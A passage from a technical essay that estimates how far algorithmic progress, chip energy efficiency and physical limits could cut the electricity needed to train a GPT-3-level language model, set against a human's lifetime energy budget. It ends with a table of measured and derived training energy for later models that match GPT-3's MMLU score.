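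OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens. With the constants that Gundlach and colleagues give for the Chinchilla formula, a model of about 15 billion parameters trained on 1.2 trillion tokens would reach the same loss with about 10²³ FLOP, a third of what GPT-3 took. This suggests that using fewer parameters and more tokens is enough to reduce compute about 3-fold at GPT-3's level, though the figure is calculated and the constants come from a different collection of text.

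### Later changes to the network

Developers have changed many parts of the transformer since 2017. Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a model of 3.6 million parameters and found mostly small savings.

| Change | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each layer's main step instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW, a method for updating the parameters, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67-fold |
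| Rotary encoding, a way of marking each token's position | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU, a different formula for the network's units | 1.17-fold |
| A simpler form of the rescaling | 1.09-fold |
| A different schedule for the size of the updates | under 1.05-fold |

These savings overlap. Four of the changes would together cut compute 3.55-fold if their effects multiplied, but a model with all four needed only 1.33 times less compute than one with none. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would do worse than it did in the Model T. Removing one modern part from a modern network may similarly exaggerate that part's importance. Multiplying small gains from separate papers therefore overstates progress.

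One later change, mixture-of-experts, was too hard to test at this size. A mixture-of-experts model divides parts of its network into many smaller ones and sends each token through only a few of them, so most of its parameters go unused for that token. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from other studies that the saving is at most 2-fold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies with higher figures, 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰. In both studies, the saving grows with the size of the run. Their estimates differ too much to settle the size of the effect, but mixture-of-experts is probably one of the scale-dependent methods.

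### The total at different sizes

Together, the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, cut the compute needed 7.9-fold at the loss a transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP. Adding generous estimates from other studies for mixture-of-experts, better training text and better ways of splitting text into tokens raises the saving to 76-fold, still 290 times short of 22,000-fold. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the saving from methods could be only about 20-fold, compared with the 32-fold improvement in chips that Moore's law alone would have given in ten years.

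The team then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly the size of a typical well-known model in 2023:

| Source | Saving at 2023 scale | Share in log terms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's balance | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All the other changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

Savings multiply, so their shares add up only on a logarithmic scale. The transformer's 352-fold saving accounts for 2.5 of the total's 3.5 orders of magnitude, or 72%. Ho and colleagues' estimate is 6.5 times that total. The gap could come from better data, small inventions that the team didn't test, or error in the extrapolation.

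The extrapolation could be far off. Anson Ho, who led the original estimate, pointed out in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI that the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the result depends on extending a line by about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% and held the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Ho and Forethought both quote totals above 20,000-fold from the paper, apparently from an earlier version and for a larger run. Little research exists on how best to train large LSTMs, and better-tuned ones might have narrowed the gap. The two scale-dependent sources still account for most of the progress after these changes.

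### What a much smaller run keeps

The whole-body energy budget is enough for about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP on the machines that trained GPT-3, and newer chips can do more computation with the same energy. Since 4 × 10²¹ FLOP is millions of times larger than the smallest comparison above, a training run of that size would keep most of the transformer's advantage. The fitted formula gives an advantage of about 950-fold at that size.

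But GPT-3 was already a transformer, so anyone reproducing its abilities can't make that saving again. The remaining savings in the table are the rebalancing, worth about 3-fold for GPT-3, and the other changes, worth 2.6-fold. Together they come to about 8-fold, though GPT-3 already used some of the smaller changes. On the same machines, its energy use has to fall 73-fold to fit the whole-body budget. Better data, better chips and newer methods would have to provide the remaining 9-fold.

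Newer methods may help less than their reputation suggests, because developers judge them by what they do for very large runs. Suppose that a company training with 10²⁶ FLOP finds a method that cuts such a run to a tenth. If the saving is constant, the method also cuts GPT-3's run to a tenth. If the saving depends on scale as the transformer's did, it is smaller for smaller runs, by this formula:

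saving = 10 × (C ÷ 10²⁶)^0.247

Here C is the size of the run before the new method, and the exponent is 1 − 0.067 ÷ 0.089, from the two fits. GPT-3's run of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP is about 320 times smaller than 10²⁶ FLOP, so the saving is 2.4-fold instead of 10-fold. If the company then finds a second method that works in the same way, that method saves only 1.9-fold, because the first has already shrunk the run.

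| GPT-3's run, on the original machines | Constant saving | Scale-dependent saving |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,287 MWh | 1,287 MWh |
| After one method | 129 MWh | 534 MWh |
| After two methods | 13 MWh | 276 MWh |

Two constant methods would bring the run under the whole-body budget of 17.5 MWh. Two scale-dependent methods would leave it 16 times too large. Adding more would never be enough, because below about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP the formula gives a saving factor of less than one, which means the new method would need more compute than the old one. A run of that size on GPT-3's machines uses 37 MWh, about twice the budget. The example leaves out better chips and makes the most pessimistic assumption, that all future methods behave like the transformer. Real progress will probably mix constant and scale-dependent methods.

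This affects the three yearly rates unequally. The slow rate, 3-fold, comes from Ho and colleagues' data, in which later models were also larger, so it includes gains from growth in model size. The gains that Gundlach and colleagues could account for come to about 2.1-fold a year over the same period, even with that growth included. The fast rate, which measures catch-up directly, is less affected, but it still comes from large models. The smaller Alibaba model that Scher used as his example took more than twice as much compute to train as GPT-3.

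### Better training data

Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on training data, but there is a growing body of argument that data has been a larger source of savings than network design. Better data saves compute because a model learns more from each token when the text is informative and close to the tasks it will face. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argued from experience in the field that few recent inventions have had a massive impact, and that better data has mattered far more than most of them. He wrote that the main exception is training on problems whose answers a program can check, which also depends on having good problems.

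Ho, at Epoch AI, argues for the importance of data by comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency improves 10-fold a year, his best guess, the newer model's methods should be about a million times as efficient. DeepSeek-V3 uses a mixture-of-experts design and other refinements, but Ho doubts that these could explain a factor of a million. Over the same years, developers moved from barely filtered web pages to heavily processed text, much of it written by other models, and began spending billions of dollars on data. He thinks distillation is the strongest example. DistilBERT, a smaller copy of Google's language model BERT, kept 97% of the original's abilities and took 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute spent on the original.

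Ho isn't sure the numbers add up, because some studies that leave out distilled models still find very fast progress. He also thinks scale-dependent methods matter, but notes that the best models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Data, he says, explains that improvement more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

The most direct test is in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, September 2026), co-written by the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. Patel and Han took one public model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text gave a 12-fold saving, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one gave a 3.7-fold saving. Changing both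 saved about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Multiplying the separate savings would give 44-fold, so here too the gains overlap.

Unlike savings from the transformer, savings from better data may be largest in small runs. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity and is harmed by learning junk, while a large one can absorb poor text along with the good. Forethought cites a paper with similar results, in which filtering the text improves models trained with little compute and harms those trained with a lot. If so, better data would help someone working on a human-sized budget more than it helps the largest developers. That budget is still hundreds of times larger than Patel and Han's biggest runs, so their 12-fold figure may be too high for it. Their tests also favor certain kinds of text. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes computer code,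 patents and medical papers, scored much lower than models trained on web pages linked from Reddit.

### Savings that happen once

Rapid progress from any of these sources may not continue. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, sorted the sources into five groups in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) and argued that several of them can't sustain an exponential decline for years.

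The first group is the core learning method. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer and the correct balance of model size and data, all improvements since 2018 add up to less than 10-fold, or about 30% a year. He also points out that a single invention can look like steady progress. If the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew tenfold between 2018 and 2025 only because training runs got larger, a trend line would show a further tenfold improvement in methods even though nobody had invented anything new.

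A second group lets models work with longer passages of text, which he considers important but couldn't put a number on.

The third group is engineering for particular hardware, such as keeping chips busy or storing numbers with fewer bits. Byrnes thinks this can save 20-fold compared with a careless first version and perhaps 3-fold later on, but the savings are limited because a chip can't be more than 100% busy and a number can't take less than one bit. In an energy calculation, busier chips already count as higher utilisation and lower-precision arithmetic as more FLOP per joule, so also counting either as a reduction in training compute would count it twice. With typical utilisation at 30% to 50%, perfect engineering could cut the energy of a run by at most a factor of two or three.

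The fourth group is data, including text that companies pay experts to write and text from larger models. The fifth is changes that Byrnes doesn't think can be measured as gains in efficiency, such as training models to follow instructions, to reason at length before answering or to handle images. These changes may matter for reaching a professional's level of ability, but nobody can calculate how much compute they save over an older method that never reached that level.

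As a check, Byrnes used nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. By Karpathy's figures, it costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes splits this 600-fold fall over seven years into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning methods, 2.5-fold from engineering and 8-fold from data. Only the methods and the data reduce the number of operations, by 40-fold together, or about 1.7-fold a year. He guessed the split to fit the total, and he says he has no experience training language models. Still, nanochat is a small run at a fixed level of ability, which is the case that matters here, and his split gives a slower decline in compute than any of the three rates.

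The limits on data are less clear. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are different selections from the same archive of web pages, and choosing better pages can only help so much. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) similarly think that filtering web text is probably a one-time gain, but that companies can keep producing data for post-training, perhaps with help from AI. Small runs may benefit less from this kind of post-training, because a model learns from checked problems only if it solves some of them. Forethought notes that small models trained this way level off far below large ones, but considers the evidence only suggestive, since nobody has measured how the compute saved by such training changes with scale.

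### Would scarce compute produce different methods?

The record of large-scale gains may partly reflect what researchers were looking for. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, compare two simple models of how capability depends on the quality of methods, A, and training compute, T:

capability = A × T

capability = min(A, T) × T

In the first model, better methods help equally at any size. In the second, which they present as an extreme case, better methods help only as far as the available compute allows. If compute stops growing, capability stops rising at T², however good the methods become. They regard the results of Gundlach and colleagues as conclusive evidence against the first model.

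They then offer another explanation for the same history. Compute was growing quickly, so researchers looked for methods that would help in larger runs, and they could test those methods because the larger runs were coming. A field short of compute would have had little reason to look for such methods and no way to check them. It might instead have found methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that inventors concentrate on saving whatever is scarce. On this view, the record reflects what researchers chose to work on, so it doesn't show how much compute a small run could save if they worked on that instead.

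Forethought's account of the same evidence is less encouraging for small runs. In this account, growing compute makes new improvements possible, and the longer researchers have been able to run experiments at a given scale, the more thoroughly they have searched for improvements there. Several companies could run experiments at GPT-3's scale by 2022, so the easiest savings at that scale may already have been found.

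A contest to train a small GPT-2-style model as fast as possible gives some evidence that there are more savings to find. Cunningham and colleagues report that contributors put the cost of human work at about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. At that price, a tenfold speed-up would cost less than $600,000, which is little for a large AI company. The price would surely rise as the easy gains ran out, and AI agents working on the same task stopped making much progress after a few thousand dollars per run. Part of the extra speed also comes from keeping the chips busier, which can only go so far. But people are still finding savings in a very small run several years after GPT-2. Companies have a commercial reason to make small models capable, because these are cheap to run, but much less reason to make them cheap to train. A serious search for ways to save compute in small runs might therefore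 find more than past progress suggests.

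## How much less electricity does each operation take, and how low can it go?

A more efficient chip saves the same share of electricity in small and large training runs, so the doubts about scale-dependent methods don't apply to hardware. But hardware improves much more slowly than methods do. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that the best AI chips have doubled their FLOP per joule every two years. At that pace, a tenfold gain takes nearly seven years, while methods take about two years even at the slow rate of 3-fold a year.

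The usual reference point is Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. It performs about 990 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second on 16-bit numbers and has a rated power of 700 watts, so its peak efficiency is 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. Meta's MTIA, a smaller chip, reaches 2.1 × 10¹².

### How fast chips have improved

Between 1946 and 2012, the number of operations a computer could perform per joule rose about a trillion-fold, doubling every 20 months on average. ENIAC, which the United States Army acquired in 1946, ran at about 500 FLOP per second and drew 150 kilowatts, according to MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, so each operation took 300 joules. The same source gives about 3.3 billion FLOP per joule for the 2012 supercomputer Titan. The pace slowed around 2000. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil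 and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a doubling time of 1.5 years before that date and 2.7 years after it.

For AI hardware, the measured rate of efficiency improvement depends on what one counts. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, fitted a trend to 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened, and counted the power of the whole system. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) followed chips doing arithmetic on 32-bit numbers only. For the newest chips, the best available figures are secondhand estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis, relayed in gu-log's blog post *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026). They put the gain in 8-bit operations per watt at 47% from Hopper, the H100's generation, to Blackwell, the next one, and at 83% from Blackwell to Rubin, Nvidia's generation for 2026.

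| What is measured | Yearly gain |
|---|---|
| Leading AI chips, to 2024 (Epoch AI) | 40% |
| Leading AI supercomputers, 16-bit, 2019 to 2025 (Pilz and colleagues) | 34% |
| AI chips, 32-bit, 2010 to 2023 (Epoch AI) | 26% |
| Nvidia's V100 (2017) to its H100 (2022), 16-bit, from rated speed and power | 26% |
| Hopper (2022) to Rubin (2026), 8-bit (gu-log) | about 28% |

The lower rates are for a fixed number format, so part of the 40% probably comes from switching to shorter numbers. A range of 25% to 40% a year covers all five figures, and the rate seems closer to the lower end, based on Nvidia's chips.

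A rough calculation for Blackwell supports the blog's figure. Epoch AI lists the B200, the main Blackwell chip, at 2.2 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit FLOP per second. AI Chip Wars (2026), an anonymous tracking page, gives its power as 1,000 watts. That works out to 2.2 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, 57% more than the H100. The B300, from August 2025, is only slightly faster in 16-bit arithmetic, at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

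### Manufacturing, specialised circuits and shorter numbers

Three changes have raised the efficiency of AI chips. Manufacturers make smaller transistors, which take less energy to switch. Designers add circuits that do only matrix multiplication, the operation that makes up most of training. Chips also work on numbers with fewer bits, which need smaller circuits and less data movement.

Comparing the V100, on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, with the H100 helps to separate these changes. The table shows each chip's rated speed in each mode divided by its rated power, which is 300 watts for the V100 and 700 watts for the H100. "Tensor cores" are Nvidia's circuits for matrix calculations.

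| FLOP per joule at peak | V100 (2017) | H100 (2022) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, general circuits | 5.3 × 10¹⁰ | 9.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1.8-fold |
| 16-bit, general circuits | 1.0 × 10¹¹ | 1.9 × 10¹¹ | 1.8-fold |
| 16-bit, tensor cores | 4.2 × 10¹¹ | 1.4 × 10¹² | 3.4-fold |
| 8-bit, tensor cores | – | 2.8 × 10¹² | – |

On either chip, halving the length of the numbers doubles the efficiency. Tensor cores multiply it by another 4 on the V100 and 7.6 on the H100. They save energy because many multiplications share one instruction and one set of control circuits, and because intermediate results travel less.

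The 1.8-fold rise on general circuits probably understates the gain from smaller transistors, because Nvidia gave much of the H100's area to tensor cores. The L40, a chip of the same generation, performs 3.0 × 10¹¹ 32-bit FLOP per joule, three times as many as the H100. The full gain from smaller transistors can't be calculated from this comparison.

Specialised circuits and shorter number formats have brought large gains. Across the chips in Epoch AI's 2023 dataset, 16-bit tensor cores were on average about 8 times as fast as 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip, and 8-bit tensor cores about 13 times as fast. Epoch AI estimates that the average speed-ups from short formats equal three to nine years of ordinary progress. Designers can't repeat these gains indefinitely, because a chip that already does nearly all its work in matrix circuits on 8-bit numbers has little left to convert.

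### When training can use shorter numbers

A shorter format saves electricity only if the model still learns properly. Training makes many small corrections to each parameter, and an 8-bit number can take only 256 different values, so rounding can wipe out a correction. A common remedy is to do most of the multiplication in a short format but add the corrections to a copy of the parameters kept in a longer format. Answering questions involves no corrections, so it can use shorter numbers than training can.

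Pilz and colleagues found that training nonetheless moved the same way between 2019 and 2025, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers and partly to 8-bit ones. NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* describes the 8-bit floating-point arithmetic built into Hopper and the 4-bit format built into Blackwell. Researchers have proposed several ways of training in 4 bits. For now, 16-bit arithmetic is the safer basis for an estimate, though a run that works in 8 bits throughout would get up to twice as much computation from the same electricity.

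Efficiency depends on the format of the numbers as well as how many bits they use. *MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Rajan and colleagues, 2024), which describes an industry benchmark of energy use, reports results for the language model BERT at two accuracy targets. Companies could meet the lower target with 8-bit integers, but the higher one required 16-bit numbers, which halved efficiency. Once chips supported 8-bit floating-point numbers, which cover a wider range of values than 8-bit integers, meeting the higher target reduced efficiency by only about 15%. These tests used a trained model, but the same trade-off between accuracy and energy applies in training.

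Claims about running finished models can also make hardware seem to improve faster than it does. Nvidia advertises up to 50 times as much output per megawatt from Blackwell as from Hopper when running the DeepSeek-R1 model, while SemiAnalysis puts the gain in the underlying 8-bit arithmetic at 47%. Nvidia attributes its larger figure to faster memory, better links between chips and the 4-bit format. These all help a model produce text for many users at once, so the 50-fold figure doesn't show how much electricity is saved in training.

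### Why real runs fall short of the peak

Arithmetic accounts for a small part of a chip's energy use. Ho and colleagues estimate that one 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). At its peak the H100 uses 0.71 picojoules per operation, so about four-fifths of the energy goes to something else, mainly moving data. Reading one bit from the chip's main memory takes about 5 picojoules, so reading a 16-bit number takes about 80, more than 500 times as much as an operation on it.

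Chips limit this energy use by using each number many times after fetching it. When data doesn't arrive fast enough, the arithmetic circuits wait. This problem, often called the memory wall, has been getting worse. Epoch AI found in 2023 that the speed of AI chips had doubled every 2.3 years, while the rate at which they read from memory had doubled only every 4 years. It cites a range of 20% to 70% of peak speed for training runs, depending on the model's size and how developers divide it among chips.

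Dividing the work among chips also takes energy, because they have to exchange results. Tschand and colleagues measured this by fine-tuning Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, on three systems of different sizes. With 64 times as many chips, fine-tuning took 93% less time but used 3.8 times as much energy. If the work had divided perfectly, the time would have fallen by about 98% and energy use would have stayed the same.

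Those two figures imply that the largest system used about 4.5 times as many chip-hours as the smallest (64 × 0.07) to do the same job. Each chip did less than a quarter as much work per hour, but power per chip fell by only about 15%. A chip waiting for data still draws most of its power, so low utilisation raises electricity use almost as much as it raises chip-hours. The test is a limited guide to full training runs, because fine-tuning is a much smaller job and only 12 of the benchmark's 1,841 results concern training.

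The benchmark also covers only part of a data centre's electricity use. Companies report power from their servers' sensors and may estimate the power of network switches. The figures omit storage machines and any cooling that the building supplies. Tschand and colleagues leave the building out because they want to compare computing systems, but a comparison with food energy should include the electricity for cooling.

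Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.44 to cover everything else, which implies that chips take about 41% of the power in the newest AI data centres. Ostrovsky also puts their share at less than half. *How much electricity does AI consume?*, by Ritchie, gives 50% to 60% for very large data centres, which makes the factor 1.7 to 2.0. Colossus, the xAI system that led the world in March 2025, had 200,000 H100-type chips and needed about 300 megawatts, or 1,500 watts per chip, which is 2.1 times the rated power. This isn't an independent measurement, because Pilz and colleagues estimate the power of many systems from chip specifications.

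All these factors multiply the chip's rated power, which Tschand and colleagues warn is often far higher than the power machines actually draw. GPT-3's overhead factor, for example, was only 1.21. A factor of 2 is a reasonable middle value for an H100, though it may be somewhat high for a well-run data centre.

### What a human energy budget buys

The brain-only budget of 3.5 MWh is 1.26 × 10¹⁰ joules, and the whole-body budget of 17.5 MWh is 6.3 × 10¹⁰. MIT FutureTech assumes 40% utilisation for an H100, the middle of Epoch AI's usual range. With total power at twice the chip's, the calculation is:

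achieved efficiency = 1.4 × 10¹² × 0.40 ÷ 2 = 2.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule

The brain-only budget is then enough for 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the whole-body budget is enough for 1.8 × 10²² FLOP. Training GPT-3 took about 90 times the smaller amount and 18 times the larger one.

| Machine | Achieved FLOP per joule | Brain-only budget buys | Whole-body budget buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100, as in GPT-3's run | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 4.3 × 10²¹ FLOP |
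| H100 | 2.8 × 10¹¹ | 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1.8 × 10²² FLOP |
| B200 | 4.4 × 10¹¹ | 5.5 × 10²¹ FLOP | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP |
| Rubin | about 8 × 10¹¹ | 1.0 × 10²² FLOP | 5.1 × 10²² FLOP |

The B200 and Rubin rows use the same utilisation and overhead as the H100 row. The Rubin row also assumes that 16-bit arithmetic improves by the same 83% as 8-bit arithmetic, which may be generous because a manufacturer can favour the shorter format. Even on that assumption, GPT-3's original training run would need about six times the whole-body budget.

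Utilisation and overhead affect the result more than the choice between neighbouring chip generations. At 20% utilisation and Epoch AI's overhead factor of 2.44, the brain-only energy budget is enough for 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP on an H100. At 70% utilisation and an overhead factor of 1.7, it is enough for 7.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, five times as much.

A run of this size should be able to reach the better end of that range because it needs few chips. At 1,400 watts per H100, including overhead, the brain-only budget covers 2,500 chip-hours. A single server with eight H100s would use up that budget in 13 days and the whole-body budget in 65 days. Chips inside one server exchange data over much faster links than chips in separate servers, so the run would avoid most of the losses that Tschand and colleagues measured.

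### How far present chip technology can go

Nearly all processors use CMOS, the standard way of building digital circuits from silicon transistors. Ho and colleagues estimated the most FLOP per joule that CMOS chips could ever reach, by adding up the energy that transistors and wires need for one operation:

energy per FLOP = Q × N + C × L × W × V²

The first product is the energy needed to switch one transistor (Q) times the number of switches (N). The rest is the energy needed to charge the wires between transistors, which depends on their capacitance per metre (C, how much charge a metre of wire stores at a given voltage), their average length (L), the number charged (W) and the supply voltage (V). For each quantity, the team chose the lowest and highest plausible values at the limit of the technology.

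| Quantity | Range at the limit |
|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Switches per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Wires charged per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The low figure of 30 switches comes from a bare circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers. It needs about 300 transistors, of which roughly a tenth switch at each step. Real chips need far more transistors, because they also have to fetch, store and direct the data. An H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is ten times as many as a bare 16-bit multiplier needs. The upper figure of 3,000 allows for a similar overhead.

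Present chips run at about 0.7 volts. The energy lost in the wires is proportional to the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage would cut that loss to a quarter. In theory, transistors can switch at 0.036 volts, but at such low voltages the difference between on and off is too small for complex circuits to work reliably, so the team set its lower bound at 0.1 volts.

Sampling at random from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule for 4-bit numbers. The energy to multiply two numbers rises roughly with the square of their length, so the team divided by 16 to get 2.9 × 10¹⁴ for 16-bit numbers, which is 207 times the H100's peak. Ho and colleagues see an even chance that gains within CMOS will stop before about 200-fold, with a range of 50-fold to 1,000-fold.

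The division by 16 may be too severe. On the V100 and H100, halving the length of the numbers doubled the rated speed rather than quadrupling it. If the energy at the limit rose only in proportion to length, the headroom for 16-bit arithmetic would be about 840-fold, still within the team's range. The starting point in 2023 was the H100, and on the estimates above Rubin has already used up nearly a factor of three. With the division by 16, that leaves about 70-fold.

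If efficiency improves 40% a year, a 207-fold gain on the H100 would take 16 years from its release, until about 2038. At 28% a year, it would take until about 2044. If the crossing comes in the next decade or so, the chips used will probably still be some distance from the limit at either rate.

With the same 40% utilisation and overhead of 2, a chip at the central limit would get 7.3 × 10²³ FLOP out of the brain-only budget, more than twice what GPT-3 took. Better chips alone could therefore eventually fit GPT-3's original training run into the energy a brain uses in 20 years. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of recent frontier models, would still need about 27 times the whole-body budget on the same chips.

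### The Landauer limit

The CMOS estimate leaves out other ways of building computers, including analogue circuits, optical links and designs that do arithmetic inside the memory. A more general limit comes from physics. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least a minimum amount of heat:

minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can power at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.

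Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) converts this into FLOP. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and produces 8, so it erases at least 8 bits. Intermediate steps add a little more, for about 10 erasures per FLOP and a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Forethought presents this as a ballpark figure in a rough research note.

The note's estimate of the remaining headroom, about 6.5 orders of magnitude, starts from 10¹³ FLOP per joule for present chips, seven times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹². The note doesn't name a chip or number format, but shorter numbers and a newer chip can explain the difference. An H100 reaches 2.8 × 10¹² with 8-bit numbers. AI Chip Wars gives Rubin's speed as 50 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations a second, 5.6 times the B200's. That puts the B200 at about 9 × 10¹² operations per joule, so 10¹³ is about right for 4-bit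 arithmetic on a Blackwell chip at its peak, before accounting for utilisation and overhead.

But Forethought's limit is for 8-bit numbers. If the B200 is twice as efficient at 8 bits as at 16, as the H100 is, the matching starting point is 4.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, which leaves 6.8 orders of magnitude of headroom. This correction hardly changes the conclusion about the distant limit, but using 10¹³ as the efficiency a training run achieves today would overstate the computation possible on a human's energy budget about 36-fold on an H100, or 23-fold on a B200.

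For 8-bit arithmetic, the Landauer limit allows about 25,000 times as many operations per joule as the central CMOS estimate. Part of the gap exists because a transistor that switched at the theoretical minimum energy would make constant errors. Ho and colleagues think storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times that much energy. Chips also switch many more transistors per operation than the 10 erasures Forethought counts, and they use energy to charge wires. No one has a working design that avoids most of this extra energy use.

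At the Landauer limit, the brain-only budget would be enough for almost 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, thousands of times more than the largest training runs use now. Computers could in principle use even less energy per operation, because the limit applies only to operations that destroy information. Reversible computing keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so it could avoid most of the heat. Ho and colleagues excluded it from their estimate because chips would need a substantial redesign, including much tighter control over the timing of signals.

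## How much electricity have models at the level of GPT-2 and GPT-3 taken?

The measured rates of progress in methods and chips imply that the energy needed to reach an old capability should fall several-fold a year. We can check this against records of real training runs. GPT-3 is the best starting point because its energy use is better documented than that of most commercial models, and later developers have often compared their models with it.

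### The estimate for GPT-3

Nobody has published a meter reading for GPT-3. The 1,287 MWh figure is based on measurements that OpenAI gave Patterson and colleagues privately. They took the number of chips, 10,000, from an Nvidia press release, which makes the run 14.8 days long. The energy figure doesn't depend on the number of chips, because a tenth as many would have taken ten times as long and used the same 3.5 million chip-hours.

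Estimates that lack those measurements can be far off. *Carbontracker* (2020) assumes that every chip ran at its peak speed of 130 trillion FLOP per second. With that chip's rated power of 250 watts and a PUE of 1.125, GPT-3 would have used about 189 MWh, a seventh of the later figure. Most of the gap comes from the assumed speed, since OpenAI's chips averaged only 24.6 trillion FLOP per second. *Energy Concerns with HPC Systems and Applications* (2023) repeats a figure of 936 MWh from another source.

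The 1,287 MWh figure is the most reliable of the three. If it is wrong, it is probably too low, because 330 watts is very little to cover a chip rated at 300 watts and its share of the server's processors, memory and fans.

### Choosing the test

Whether a model matches GPT-3 depends on the test. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, Google's T5 scored 90.3 and GPT-3 scored 71.8, according to Kaliaperumal's *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026). T5 came out in October 2019, about seven months before GPT-3, and Patterson and colleagues put its training energy at 86 MWh, a fifteenth of GPT-3's. But T5's developers had to train it further for the tasks, while GPT-3 worked from a few examples in its prompt. GPT-3's main advance was its ability to take on new tasks without more training.

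MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a fairer test for this purpose. Its multiple-choice questions cover 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law, and guessing scores 25%. Kaliaperumal gives GPT-3's score as 43.9%, with five worked examples in the prompt, and GPT-4's as 86.4%. MMLU allows the longest comparison because nearly all developers of language models have reported scores on it since.

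### Runs that reached GPT-3's score

Developers calculate electricity use in different ways. For LLaMA and Llama 2, Meta multiplied the chip-hours by the chip's full rated power and by the PUE. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that publishes the code, data and logs of its OLMo models, instead measures the power its chips draw. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) logged the power of one server's chips several times a second and multiplied it by the number of servers.

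Neither method counts the rest of the server, such as its processors and fans. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) accounts for it with a factor of 1.74, taken from Epoch AI. The second-to-last column of the table below applies that factor to every model except GPT-3, whose 330 watts are supposed to include the rest of the server already. That column is the right one to compare with human energy budgets.

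| Model | MMLU score | Training compute (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Chips and cooling (MWh) | Whole facility (MWh) | Type of energy figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 43.9 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 3.5 million (V100) | – | 1,287 | Derived from measured speed and power |
| LLaMA-13B, February 2023 | 46.9 | 7.8 × 10²² | 135,000 (A100) | 59 | 103 | Derived from chip-hours |
| Llama 2 7B, July 2023 | 45.3 | 8.4 × 10²² | 184,000 (A100) | 81 | 141 | Derived from chip-hours |
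| Phi-2, December 2023 | 56 | 2.3 × 10²² | 32,000 (A100) | 14 | 25 | Derived from chip-hours |
| OLMo 7B, April 2024 version | 52 | about 10²³ | about 130,000 (H100) | 95 | 165 | Metered chips |
| OLMoE, September 2024 | 54 | 3 × 10²² | about 75,000 (H100) | 54 | 94 | Metered chips |
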